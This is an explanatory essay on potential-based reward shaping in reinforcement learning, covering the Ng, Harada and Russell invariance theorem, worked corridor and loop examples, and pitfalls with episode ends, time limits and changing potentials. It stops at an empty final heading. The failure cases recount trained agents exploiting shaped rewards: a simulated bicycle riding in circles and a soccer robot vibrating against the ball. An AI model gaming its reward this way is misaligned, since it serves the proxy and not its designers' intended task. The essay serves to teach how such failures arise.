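# Potential-based reward shaping and the line between derived and added ends

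## Reward, value and shaping: the background

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer decides what earns reward, and often adds extra reward to guide the program while it is still learning. Engineers call this reward shaping. The extra reward can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also teach the program something its designer never wanted. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based extra reward never changes which behaviour is best. Their result may also be useful outside engineering, because it looks like a test of whether a rewarded thing counts only as a means to the task or has become an end of its own. Judging whether it is such a test requires some vocabulary.

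### States, actions and returns

A small example helps explain the terms. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, uses a world of five squares in a row. Turned on its side, it is a corridor with a pit at the left end, a goal at the right end, and squares A, B and C in between. The program, called the agent, starts on A, B or C and can move one square left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for entering any other square. The trip ends when the agent reaches the pit or the goal.

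Each square is a *state*, and the moves left and right are *actions*. A *transition* is a step from one state to the next. Transitions in the corridor are certain, but a robot's wheels may slip, so in general the problem includes the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each transition. Together, these make a *Markov decision process*, the field's standard formal model. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

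The last ingredient is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from A to the goal collects rewards of 0, 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.81. If it first steps to B and back, the reward of 1 arrives two steps later and the return falls to about 0.66. Discounting therefore favours short routes. Murphy interprets discounting as the agent acting as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending after every step. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so an agent on A or B has no reason to prefer one direction. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the return, so on B a step left is as good as a step right, provided the agent eventually turns round.

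A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. An asterisk marks the best policy, so V\* and Q\* are its value function and Q-function. In the corridor, the best policy is to always move right. Here are the numbers for γ = 0.9, along with the values under a policy that flips a fair coin at every step.

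| Square | Reward for entering | V\* (best policy) | Value (coin-flipping) | Q\* of left | Q\* of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| A | 0 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Goal | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The entries hang together through a relation known as Bellman's equation. If s′ is the state that follows from taking action a in state s, then

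Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

where E denotes the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Moving left from B earns nothing and lands the agent on A, where the best it can do is 0.81, so the Q-value is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. To act optimally the agent needs only to pick, in each state, an action with the highest Q\*. The comparison is always between actions open to it in the same state.

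### Ends and means

The table shows how reward and value differ. The agent gets no reward for entering square C, which has a value of 1, and a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which has a value of 0 because nothing follows it. The value of C also depends on how the agent acts and on the reward at the goal. It drops to 0.67 if the agent chooses its moves by coin flip, and to 0, along with the value of every other square, if the designer removes the goal's reward. The reward for entering C is 0 in all these cases.

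This is close to how philosophers distinguish ends from means. Something has *terminal value* if it is worth having as an end in itself, and *derived value* if it is worth having only because it leads to something else of worth. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) make this connection explicit in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where the reward function expresses a person's terminal goals and the value function captures what is worth reaching on the way to them. In their example, an AI assistant watches a woman called Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The same choice could mean that she enjoys vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or that she dislikes them and eats them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

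The correspondence rests on something like the "reward hypothesis", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's idea that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", which seems right. The hypothesis is a substantive assumption about Alice, but it is harmless in the corridor, because the designer stipulated the reward there and there is nothing further to be right or wrong about. Even in the corridor, calling the prize an "end" means only that the designer wrote it into the problem as one, which leaves open what the agent is pursuing.

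### Why designers add reward

The corridor has a *sparse* reward, meaning that nearly every transition gives a reward of zero. This doesn't matter with only three squares. But an untrained agent moves more or less at random, and if it starts next to the pit with ninety-nine squares between the pit and the goal, it falls into the pit on about ninety-nine trips out of a hundred.

Those trips teach it nothing about where the goal is. Temporal difference learning, one of the standard learning rules, keeps an estimate V(s) for every state and corrects it after each step:

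V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. If all the estimates start at zero and the agent earns no reward, the bracket is zero at every step and the table never changes. Even after the agent reaches the goal, the estimates for positions farther away rise slowly. In the short corridor with η = 0.5, the first trip that ends at the goal raises the estimate for C to 0.5 and leaves A and B unchanged. A second trip, straight from A to the goal, raises B to 0.225. A stays at zero until a third trip raises it to about 0.1. A longer corridor needs correspondingly more trips, and the agent must first reach the goal by chance before any estimate changes.

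So designers supply hints by adding a *shaping term* F to the *base reward* R, which expresses the task itself. The agent then trains on R + F. Murphy describes F as prior knowledge about what good states look like. Marklund and colleagues write that designers often reward means as well as ends, because an agent that receives frequent reward learns useful behaviour sooner. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites the video game Dota 2 as a very complicated environment in which shaping helped agents reach state-of-the-art play.

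An obvious hint in the corridor is a small bonus for every step to the right. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent gets useful feedback from its first rightward step, and walking to the goal is still the best policy. With a bonus of 0.5, walking to the goal from B returns 1.85, but shuttling between B and C forever, collecting the bonus on every second step, returns 2.63. Above a bonus of about 0.27, the best policy never enters the goal. The designer wanted to reward progress, but the bonus rewards any step to the right, and the agent can keep collecting it by stepping left in between.

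### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle. Their agent had to learn to keep the bicycle upright and, at the same time, to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal, and the part that headed away brought no penalty. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the circling was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

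Klassen also gives a simpler example than the corridor above. There is no discounting, every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn a net reward of 1. The agent can repeat these two steps without limit, so repeating them eventually earns more than reaching the goal, even if the designer raises the goal's reward from 100 to a million.

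The other classic failure is a soccer-playing robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, because a player who never touches the ball won't score. According to Forbes and colleagues, who credit Ng and colleagues, the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it over and over. Murphy presents the same case as something that *might* happen. The bicycle case is better evidence because the experimenters described what they rewarded and what behavior resulted. But the soccer story is plausible and involves the same mechanism.

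In both cases the designers directly rewarded something with derived value. In the base task, touching the ball was valuable only because it can lead to goals. The shaped reward made it valuable even when no goal followed. Touching the ball thus became an *added end*, which is something that the shaped reward makes worth pursuing for itself although the base reward does not. Such failures were familiar by 1999, when Ng and colleagues wrote of "well-known 'bugs'" in shaping and traced some of them to shaping terms that lack the potential-based form.

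### What the reward makes best, and what the network pursues

Saying that the agent in the bicycle case "wanted" to ride in circles conflates two questions that need separate answers.

One question is which behaviour a reward function makes optimal. The states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and reward mathematically determine the set of optimal policies. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.5, shuttling is optimal whether or not anyone ever trains an agent there. The bicycle and soccer robot failures came from the reward function itself. The experimenters wrote down a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour, and the agents learned that behaviour.

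The other question is what a system trained on that reward comes to pursue, which depends partly on how it learns. Outside toy problems, the policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes a description of the state and outputs a probability for each action. Many systems train two networks together. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses the actions, and the *critic* estimates the value function. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate and less likely to choose those that turn out worse.

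A network trained this way is not guaranteed to pursue what is best under the reward function. Suppose a network has trained only in the corridor, without any bonus, and always walks right. It may have learned to head for the goal or simply to go right. Both produce the same actions and earn the same reward on every training trip, so the reward function does not determine which one the network learned. An experimenter could find out by moving the goal to the left end and watching where the agent goes.

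With shaping, too, a trained network's behaviour can differ from what the reward favours, in either direction. A network trained with the excessive bonus of 0.5 might still walk to the goal, because training stopped before it found the loop. And a network trained with a harmless bonus, one that leaves walking to the goal optimal, might acquire a lasting tendency to seek out whatever earned the bonus, even in new surroundings where doing so no longer serves the task. We will call this *absorption*. A proof about optimal policies can rule out the shuttling agent's problem, which was that the reward favoured the loop. Whether the proof has any bearing on absorption depends on what training does to the weights.

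## The theorem: why a difference of potentials changes nothing

The bonus for stepping right in the corridor was safe only below about 0.27. Finding that threshold meant solving the task, which designers can't do in advance for harder problems. Ng and colleagues looked for shaping terms that are safe in every task, whatever its transitions and base reward, and found exactly one family.

### The statement

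Take a Markov decision process M with finitely many states, a base reward R and a discount factor γ. Adding a shaping term F, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state, produces a second process M′ that differs from M only in its reward, R + F. The shaping term is *potential-based* if there is a function Φ, the *potential*, that gives every state a number and satisfies

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

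for every state s, action a and next state s′. The designer can choose Φ freely. Usually it is a rough estimate of how promising each state is, so the agent gains reward when it moves somewhere more promising and loses reward when it moves back.

The theorem has two halves:

- *Sufficiency.* If F is potential-based, every optimal policy in M′ is optimal in M, and vice versa.
- *Necessity.* If F is not potential-based, there exist transition probabilities and a base reward for which no optimal policy in M′ is optimal in M.

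When γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that the potential of that state be zero.

### A loop with four states

Klassen explains the idea with a small circuit for the bicycle, in which the agent can step both ways. A one-way loop through states s1, s2, s3 and s4 makes the arithmetic shorter. Each step gives a reward of −1. From s4 the agent can return to s1 or leave for the goal, where it receives a reward of 100. For now, rewards are not discounted.

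To encourage progress from s1 to s4, the designer could give a plain bonus of 3 for each of the three forward steps. Alternatively, the designer could assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four states and 0 to the goal.

| Step | Base reward | With plain bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 → s2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| s2 → s3 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| s3 → s4 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| s4 → s1 | −1 | −1 | −10 |
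| s4 → goal | +99 | +99 | +90 |
| *One full lap* | −4 | +5 | −4 |
| *From s1 straight to the goal* | +96 | +105 | +96 |

The two schemes are identical on the forward steps but differ at s4. With the plain bonus, the agent can return to s1 for the usual reward of −1 and earn the three bonuses again, so each lap adds 5. After 22 laps it has 110, which is more than the 105 it would get by going straight to the goal. The potential subtracts a further 9 on the step from s4 to s1, cancelling the 9 added on the forward steps. A lap is therefore worth −4, as it was before shaping, and going to the goal is still worth 96.

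At s4, the agent loses 9 whether it leaves for the goal or steps back to s1, so the deduction doesn't discourage it from reaching the goal. Leaving still earns 100 more on that move than stepping back, as in the base task, and only this difference affects the choice.

Strictly, the undiscounted version of the theorem doesn't cover this loop, because an agent that circles forever never reaches a final state. Discounting removes the problem. With γ = 0.99, the returns are as follows.

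| Policy | Base reward | With plain bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| From s1, straight to the goal | 93.1 | 102.0 | 93.1 |
| From s1, circling forever | −100.0 | 126.1 | −100.0 |
| From s3, straight to the goal | 97.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| From s3, circling forever | −100.0 | 124.6 | −106.0 |

The plain bonus makes circling the better policy from both starting points. Shaping with the potential leaves the returns from s1 unchanged, because s1 has a potential of 0, and lowers both returns from s3 by 6, which is the potential of s3.

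### First proof: the terms cancel

To see why the reduction is always exactly the potential of the starting state, let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the states an agent passes through, under any policy at all. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards over the first T steps is

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(x_T) − Φ(x_{T−1})]

The first bracket contains +γΦ(x₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(x₁). The same happens with γ²Φ(x₂) and with every later state except the last. What remains is

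γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*. If γ is less than 1 and the potential is bounded, as it must be with finitely many states, the first part shrinks to zero as T grows. Over an infinite run the shaping rewards therefore add up to −Φ(x₀). This number depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy from that state by the same amount. In a run that stops after finitely many steps, the first part can remain and change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removes it by setting the potential of the last state to zero.

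The cancellation also explains the γ in front of Φ(s′). Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, mentions that practitioners sometimes omit it and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ below 1, the terms then no longer cancel completely, leaving −Φ(x₀) plus a discounted sum of (1 − γ)Φ over all the states the agent enters. With γ = 0.99, this amounts to a reward of one per cent of the potential each time the agent enters a state, and the agent can collect it indefinitely by staying where the potential is high.

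Parr introduces the theorem through loops. In the undiscounted case, potential-based shaping rewards sum to zero around any closed loop, so an agent gains nothing by going round it. This intuition is good but doesn't carry over literally to γ < 1. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that steps around a loop can have positive shaping rewards, so claiming that a cycle generates none is too strong.

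Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent stands still in a state with a potential of −10. Each step gives it a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and over an unlimited run the discounted rewards add up to 10. If it leaves immediately for a region where the potential is zero, it gets 10 on the first step and nothing afterwards. The agent therefore earns shaping reward by standing still, but it can't earn more in total than it would have earned by leaving.

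### Second proof: subtracting the potential from the Q-values

The proof that Klassen presents from the 1999 paper uses Bellman's equation. In the base task,

Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, which changes nothing:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

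The −Φ(s′) can sit inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. The middle of the right-hand side is now the shaping term F. If Q̂ stands for Q\* − Φ, the equation reads

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is Bellman's equation for the shaped task M′. For γ < 1 the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ is the optimal Q-function of M′, and therefore Q′\* = Q\* − Φ.

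Shaping therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the same actions have the highest Q-value before and after. An agent that chooses among them behaves optimally in both the original and the shaped task.

### Near-optimal policies and the whole ranking

Neither argument depends on the policy being optimal. The telescoping sum works for any sequence of states, and the Bellman argument works for a fixed policy π if one replaces the maximum with an average over the actions that π chooses. So for every policy,

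V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where V and V′ are its value functions in the base task and the shaped task. If one policy is better than another by 2 from some state in the base task, it is better by 2 in the shaped task as well. Training rarely ends at a perfect policy, so this matters in practice: a policy that falls slightly short of the best return under R + F falls short by the same amount under R.

The ranking stays the same however large the potential is. If we multiply the potentials in the loop by a thousand, to 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000, then without discounting the agent earns 2,999 on each forward step and loses 8,901 when it leaves for the goal. The trip's total reward is still 96.

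The potential doesn't have to be accurate, either. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this. It uses potentials that estimate how close a state is to the goal, and the ordering of policies stays the same even if the estimates are wrong. A designer can also revise the potential during training. However, the theorem only concerns which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds one. Parr warns that a terrible potential can slow down learning and waste exploration.

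The same subtraction works with several agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) covers games in which each player has its own reward and its own potential. The counterpart of an optimal policy in these games is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Shaping lowers player i's value for every joint action in state s by the same amount, Φᵢ(s). It therefore doesn't change which deviations benefit a player, so the equilibria are the same with and without shaping.

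### What necessity rules out

The second half of the theorem is easier to misread because its meaning depends on the order of "for every" and "there exists". For every shaping term without the potential form, there exists *some* task in which the term changes the optimum, but it may not change the optimum in the designer's own task.

A small example shows how such a task arises. From state s the agent can go directly to a resting state x, where nothing more happens, or make a detour through s′. A shaping term F adds 3 on the step from s to s′ and nothing elsewhere. If F were potential-based, the agent would collect the same shaping total, −Φ(s), on both routes. It collects 0 on the direct route and 3 on the detour, so F is not potential-based. If the base reward is 1.5 for the direct step and 0 for all others, the direct route is best by 1.5 in the base task. In the shaped task the agent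 earns 1.5 on the direct route and 3 on the detour, so the detour is best.

The same construction works for any shaping term without the potential form. If we can choose the transitions, we can find two routes from the same state with different shaping totals. We then pick a base reward that favours the route with the lower total by half the difference between the totals. The argument is even shorter when F rewards one action more than another for reaching the same state, because the two routes then differ only in the action.

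But the same F would have been harmless if the base reward for the direct step had been 10. The bonus of 0.1 in the corridor is also harmless. It is not potential-based, but walking to the goal remains optimal because the prize of 1 outweighs it. If the prize were cut to 0.3 and every transition stayed the same, the threshold for the bonus would fall to about 0.08, and the bonus of 0.1 would make shuttling between B and C optimal.

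The necessity half of the theorem concerns shaping terms that preserve the best policy under every base reward. Doubling the reward is therefore not a counterexample, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged and amounts to adding F = R, which generally lacks the potential form. Adding the same F to a base reward of −R/2 gives +R/2, which reverses every preference the agent had. Ng and colleagues mention positive rescaling separately, as a transformation familiar from utility theory.

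Designers sometimes use this kind of special relation between the base reward and the shaping term. *Robusta* (2021), which trains an agent to select input features for a classifier, includes a proof for the case where the shaping rewards in every episode add up, without discounting, to the base reward at the end. The shaped return is then twice the base return, so the ranking of policies can't change. But a designer has to establish that relation for each task, since it may not hold for another.

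Ng and colleagues acknowledge this in their abstract, writing that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) later characterised the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which is wider than potential shaping. So a potential-based term is safe without further inspection, but one has to look at the task to find out whether any other term is safe or harmful.

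### Potential shaping as a gradient

The necessity proof by Ng and colleagues has a weakness, because the task in which a shaping term fails may be bizarre. The proof allows any transition probabilities, including ones that let an agent jump from any state to any other in a single step. A designer who knows that the agent can move only between neighbouring squares on a grid might hope that this restriction makes more shaping terms safe.

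*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) adapts the physics of potentials to decision processes. In physics, the energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the start and the end, not on the path between them. Physicists call a force field like gravity *conservative* and describe it as the gradient of a potential. In the paper's version, states are the nodes of a graph and the allowed transitions are its edges. The "gradient" of Φ along an edge from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term. The return, which is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, corresponds to the sum of a force along a path.

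They call a reward function conservative if any two infinite paths from the same state have the same return. The telescoping sum shows that the gradient of a bounded potential is conservative. They also proved the converse, and the proof is short. If all paths from s have the same return under F, define Φ(s) as minus that return. A path from s can begin with the step to s′ and continue from there, so

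−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′)

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Any shaping term that makes all paths from each state equal is therefore a difference of potentials, and the formula for Φ gives the potential.

If a shaping term F preserves the set of optimal policies for every base reward, it also preserves the ranking of all policies. Suppose the base reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, and must remain optimal when F is the only reward. F must therefore give every policy the same return from a given starting distribution. Adding F to any other base reward shifts the returns of all policies by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

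The last step, from equal policies to equal paths, requires the agent to have enough control. Jenner and colleagues therefore assume that the graph has *distinguishing actions*, meaning that if the agent might go from s to s′ or to s″, one action could lead to s′ and a different one to s″. We can then choose transition probabilities that let the agent follow either of two given paths with certainty. Since all policies do equally well under F, the two paths have equal returns. F is therefore conservative, and so it is a difference of potentials.

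This result applies to a designer who knows that the world is a grid but is unsure where the walls are or how often the robot slips. Potential-based terms are still the only ones that are safe for every base reward and all transition probabilities that fit the graph. The claim covers all of these cases together, so it is consistent with the bonus of 0.1 being harmless in the corridor. The result also shows that necessity doesn't depend on teleportation. Jenner and colleagues leave open whether an even weaker condition would be enough.

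Their calculus also includes a local test, which compares the returns under F of two two-step paths with the same start and the same end. They call the pair of paths a *diamond* and the difference in returns the *curl*. For a potential-based term, the curl is always zero. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the agent can leave B and come back through C or through A. If it goes through C, it earns the bonus of 0.1 for a step to the right immediately, for a return of 0.1. If it goes through A, it earns the bonus one step later, for a return of 0.09. The curl is 0.01, so no potential could produce this bonus. Jenner and colleagues proved the converse, that zero curl everywhere implies a potential, for graphs where any two steps out of the same state can be completed to a diamond.

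Finally, they showed that on a finite graph every reward function splits into a gradient and a remainder, and that the remainder is unique once weights are assigned to the states and transitions. Two reward functions that differ by a potential-based term have the same remainder, so comparing remainders ignores differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. The remainder is a convenient representative of its family of equivalent rewards, but different weights may give a different representative.

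### The ideal potential

Since any potential preserves the ranking, a designer can choose one purely for how much it helps the agent learn. Klassen, following the 1999 paper, singles out Φ = V\*, the optimal value function of the base task. With this choice, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero, because V′\* = V\* − Φ.

In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the potentials of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00, and the pit and the goal have a potential of 0.

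| Step | Base reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → pit | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| A → B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| B → C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C → B | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| C → goal | 1 | −1.00 | 0 |

Every step to the right now earns exactly zero, and every step to the left earns a negative reward, Q\* − V\*, which measures how far the step falls short of the best action. This removes the delay that made the original task hard, so an agent that considered only its immediate reward would act perfectly here, though it would do badly in the base task. Even the step into the goal earns nothing extra, which makes it harder to infer the agent's ends from the shaped reward.

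Parr makes the same point with *value iteration*, a method that computes V\* by repeatedly applying Bellman's equation to a table of estimates. If the table starts at zero and the potential is V\*, the first pass leaves every entry at zero, so the computation is finished.

A designer who already had V\* would not need to train an agent, so the practical aim is to find an approximation that is easy to compute. Parr's example is a pole balanced on a cart, where the designer penalises only a crash. All the other states look alike to the agent until the penalty has propagated backwards through its value estimates. With a potential equal to minus the pole's angle from upright, the agent's first few movements give it evidence that tipping is bad, and the optimal policy stays the same.

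### The original experiments

Ng and colleagues tested two such approximations, which Klassen describes. The first task was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent chose to move north, south, east or west, and the move succeeded with probability 0.8; otherwise, the agent went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting. The random moves ensure that every policy eventually reaches the goal, so the undiscounted theorem applies.

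For the potential they estimated how long the rest of the trip would take. From most squares, an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average. An agent d squares away, counting moves along the grid lines, therefore needs roughly d/0.8 steps at a cost of 1 each, which gives

Φ₀(s) = −d/0.8

Shaping adds 1.25 to the agent's reward for each square it moves closer to the goal and subtracts 1.25 for each square it moves away. After the step penalty of 1, moving closer earns 0.25 and moving away loses 2.25, whereas both lose 1 in the base task. On a ten-by-ten grid where the start is 18 squares from the goal, every trip from start to goal collects a total shaping reward of 22.5, whether it is direct or roundabout.

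They plotted learning curves for agents with no shaping, with Φ₀ and with 0.5Φ₀. The 0.5Φ₀ agent is a useful comparison because its potential gets the direction of progress right but halves the distances. A designer with only a vague idea of the task might well end up with something similar.

In the second task the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The description of the state included which flags it already had. Here the potential used progress through the subgoals and ignored the agent's exact position:

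Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

The number n counts the subgoals the agent has completed, and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps the task requires. The formula divides the task into five equal legs, one to each of the four flags and one to the goal, and the 0.5 places the agent halfway through its current leg. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45, rises by 10 each time the agent picks up the right flag, and rises by the last 5 at the goal.

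Like the reward for touching the ball that made the soccer robot vibrate, this shaping rewards a subgoal. But the agent can't collect the same flag twice, because the state records which flags it has. The shaping rewards total 45 on every completed trip, however long it takes. Ng and colleagues also tried a second potential, Φ₁, with a more finely tuned estimate of the remaining steps, and again compared both with an agent without shaping.

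The paper's abstract reports that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials can substantially reduce learning time. Both tasks are small, and in both the designers knew enough to make a sensible estimate of V\*, so the experiments are evidence about how good potentials perform in favourable conditions. The paper had a large influence all the same. According to Parr, everybody changed how they do shaping after it, and the method is still in use.

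## Where the guarantee holds and where it lapses

The telescoping sum leaves a term γᵀΦ(x_T), which depends on the last state of a run, and shaping preserves the ranking of policies as long as that term vanishes. Designers can easily violate this condition without noticing, because the shaping term still looks like a difference of potentials. The corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a prize of 1 at the goal, shows what then goes wrong.

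### The end of an episode

Grześ requires the final state of an *episode* (one run from start to finish) to have a potential of zero. Otherwise, the agent keeps an amount of shaping reward that depends on where and when it finished.

Suppose the designer gives every square a potential of 1 and sets the goal's to 0, but forgets to do the same for the pit, which also ends the trip. From A, falling into the pit returns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while walking to the goal returns 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. The pit has become an added end because falling into it now gives the higher return.

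Giving the pit and the goal the same potential doesn't solve the problem. If every square, including those two, has a potential of 5, each step brings a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. An agent on A then does better to enter the pit, which returns −0.5, than to go to the goal, which returns about −0.55. A constant potential favors no square over another, yet here it makes ending early worth pursuing for its own sake. Without discounting this wouldn't happen, because the shaping reward for each step would be 5 − 5 = 0.

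### Time limits

Experimenters usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in, and few states have a potential of zero.

Let C have a potential of 2 and every other square 0, and stop the episode after three steps. From B, walking to the goal returns 0.9. Stepping to C, back to B and to C again returns 0.9³ × 2, or about 1.46, so the agent gets a higher return by ending on C than by reaching the goal. If the limit is long enough, discounting shrinks the return from ending on C until the goal is better. But with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 51 steps, ending on C still returns 1.20, against 0.99 for the goal.

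The right repair depends on why there is a time limit. If the task ends at the limit, the designer can treat the cut-off as a final state with a potential of zero, which cancels the potential left over at the last state. The state must then include the time, because the same square is final at one time and not at another. If the limit is only there to make training convenient, the learning rule can use the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. An accurate critic estimates V(x_T) − Φ(x_T) in the shaped task, and the −Φ(x_T) term cancels the leftover potential exactly.

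### One discount factor

The shaping term has to use the same γ that the agent uses to discount its rewards. Leaving γ out, as in Parr's example, can change which behaviour is best.

Suppose B and C have a potential of 2, the other squares have 0, and the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent discounts at 0.9. Shuttling between B and C returns 0. Entering the goal from C gives a reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −2, so going from B through C to the goal returns −0.9, and shuttling forever is better. With the correct shaping reward, 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), each shuttling step would give −0.2, for a discounted total of −2, and going to the goal would be better, with a return of −1.1.

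If the shaping term uses a factor γ_F in place of the discount factor γ, the agent receives an extra (γ_F − γ)Φ(s′) each time it enters a state s′. When γ_F is less than γ, this extra term penalizes the agent for entering states with high potential.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer's estimate of how promising a state is may improve as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change without losing policy invariance, provided that each value carries the right time stamp. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give their formula as

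F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t + 1 the time at which it arrives in s′. The amount subtracted on leaving a state is then the amount credited on entering it, even if the potential has changed in the meantime.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and C's potential is 5 when the agent arrives, drops to 0 while it stays there, and recovers while it is away. A program that looks up both potentials when the agent leaves a state gives a reward of 4.5 for entering C and no penalty for leaving, so the agent can collect 4.5 on every visit. With the correct time stamps, the program uses the potential C had when the agent arrived, so leaving brings a penalty of 5. Discounted by one step, that penalty is 4.5, which cancels the reward for entering.

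Even with correct time stamps, values the agent learned earlier can mislead it. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount only if the agent has learned all those values under the same potential. If two actions are equally good, but the agent last tried one when Φ(s) was 0 and the other when it was 5, the second looks worse by 5 until the agent tries it again. Bahrpeyma, surveying twelve families of adaptive reward methods, asks under which conditions the guarantee holds with buffers of stored experience, critics that learn from their own estimates, and programs that rescale rewards. The survey also lists as an open problem how fast a shaping signal can change before it destabilises the learner.

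Devlin and Kudenko's result covers bonuses that change over time only if they are derived from a potential. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping code for small grid worlds and revise it after short training runs. Their bonuses don't have the potential form, and they acknowledge that no invariance follows. A bonus given once per episode, say for picking up a key, can't build up through repetition, but it can still make a route that collects the key score higher than a shorter route that doesn't need it. Bonuses given at every step are worse, since they can favour longer episodes. Still, in a task where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the method raised success from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. Shaping can work well without the theorem's guarantee, but the designer then has to check the result.

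### Potentials over actions

Sometimes a designer knows which move is good without knowing how good the states are. "Go right" is advice about an action. Wiewiora and co-authors extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, which Behboudian and colleagues write as

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is choosing. The optimal Q-values therefore fall by different amounts for different actions in the same state. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add the potential back and pick the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

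Without this step, good advice can lead the agent to the worse action. On square B, moving right has a Q-value of 0.90 and moving left 0.73. If the designer recommends right by giving it a potential of 1 and left a potential of 0, the shaped values are −0.10 and 0.73, so an agent that follows them moves left. The agent received the credit for choosing right one step earlier, through the term γΦ(s′, a′), and on B the shaping only subtracts Φ(s, a). Policy invariance here therefore depends on the selection rule as well as the shaped reward.

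### Turning any bonus into a potential

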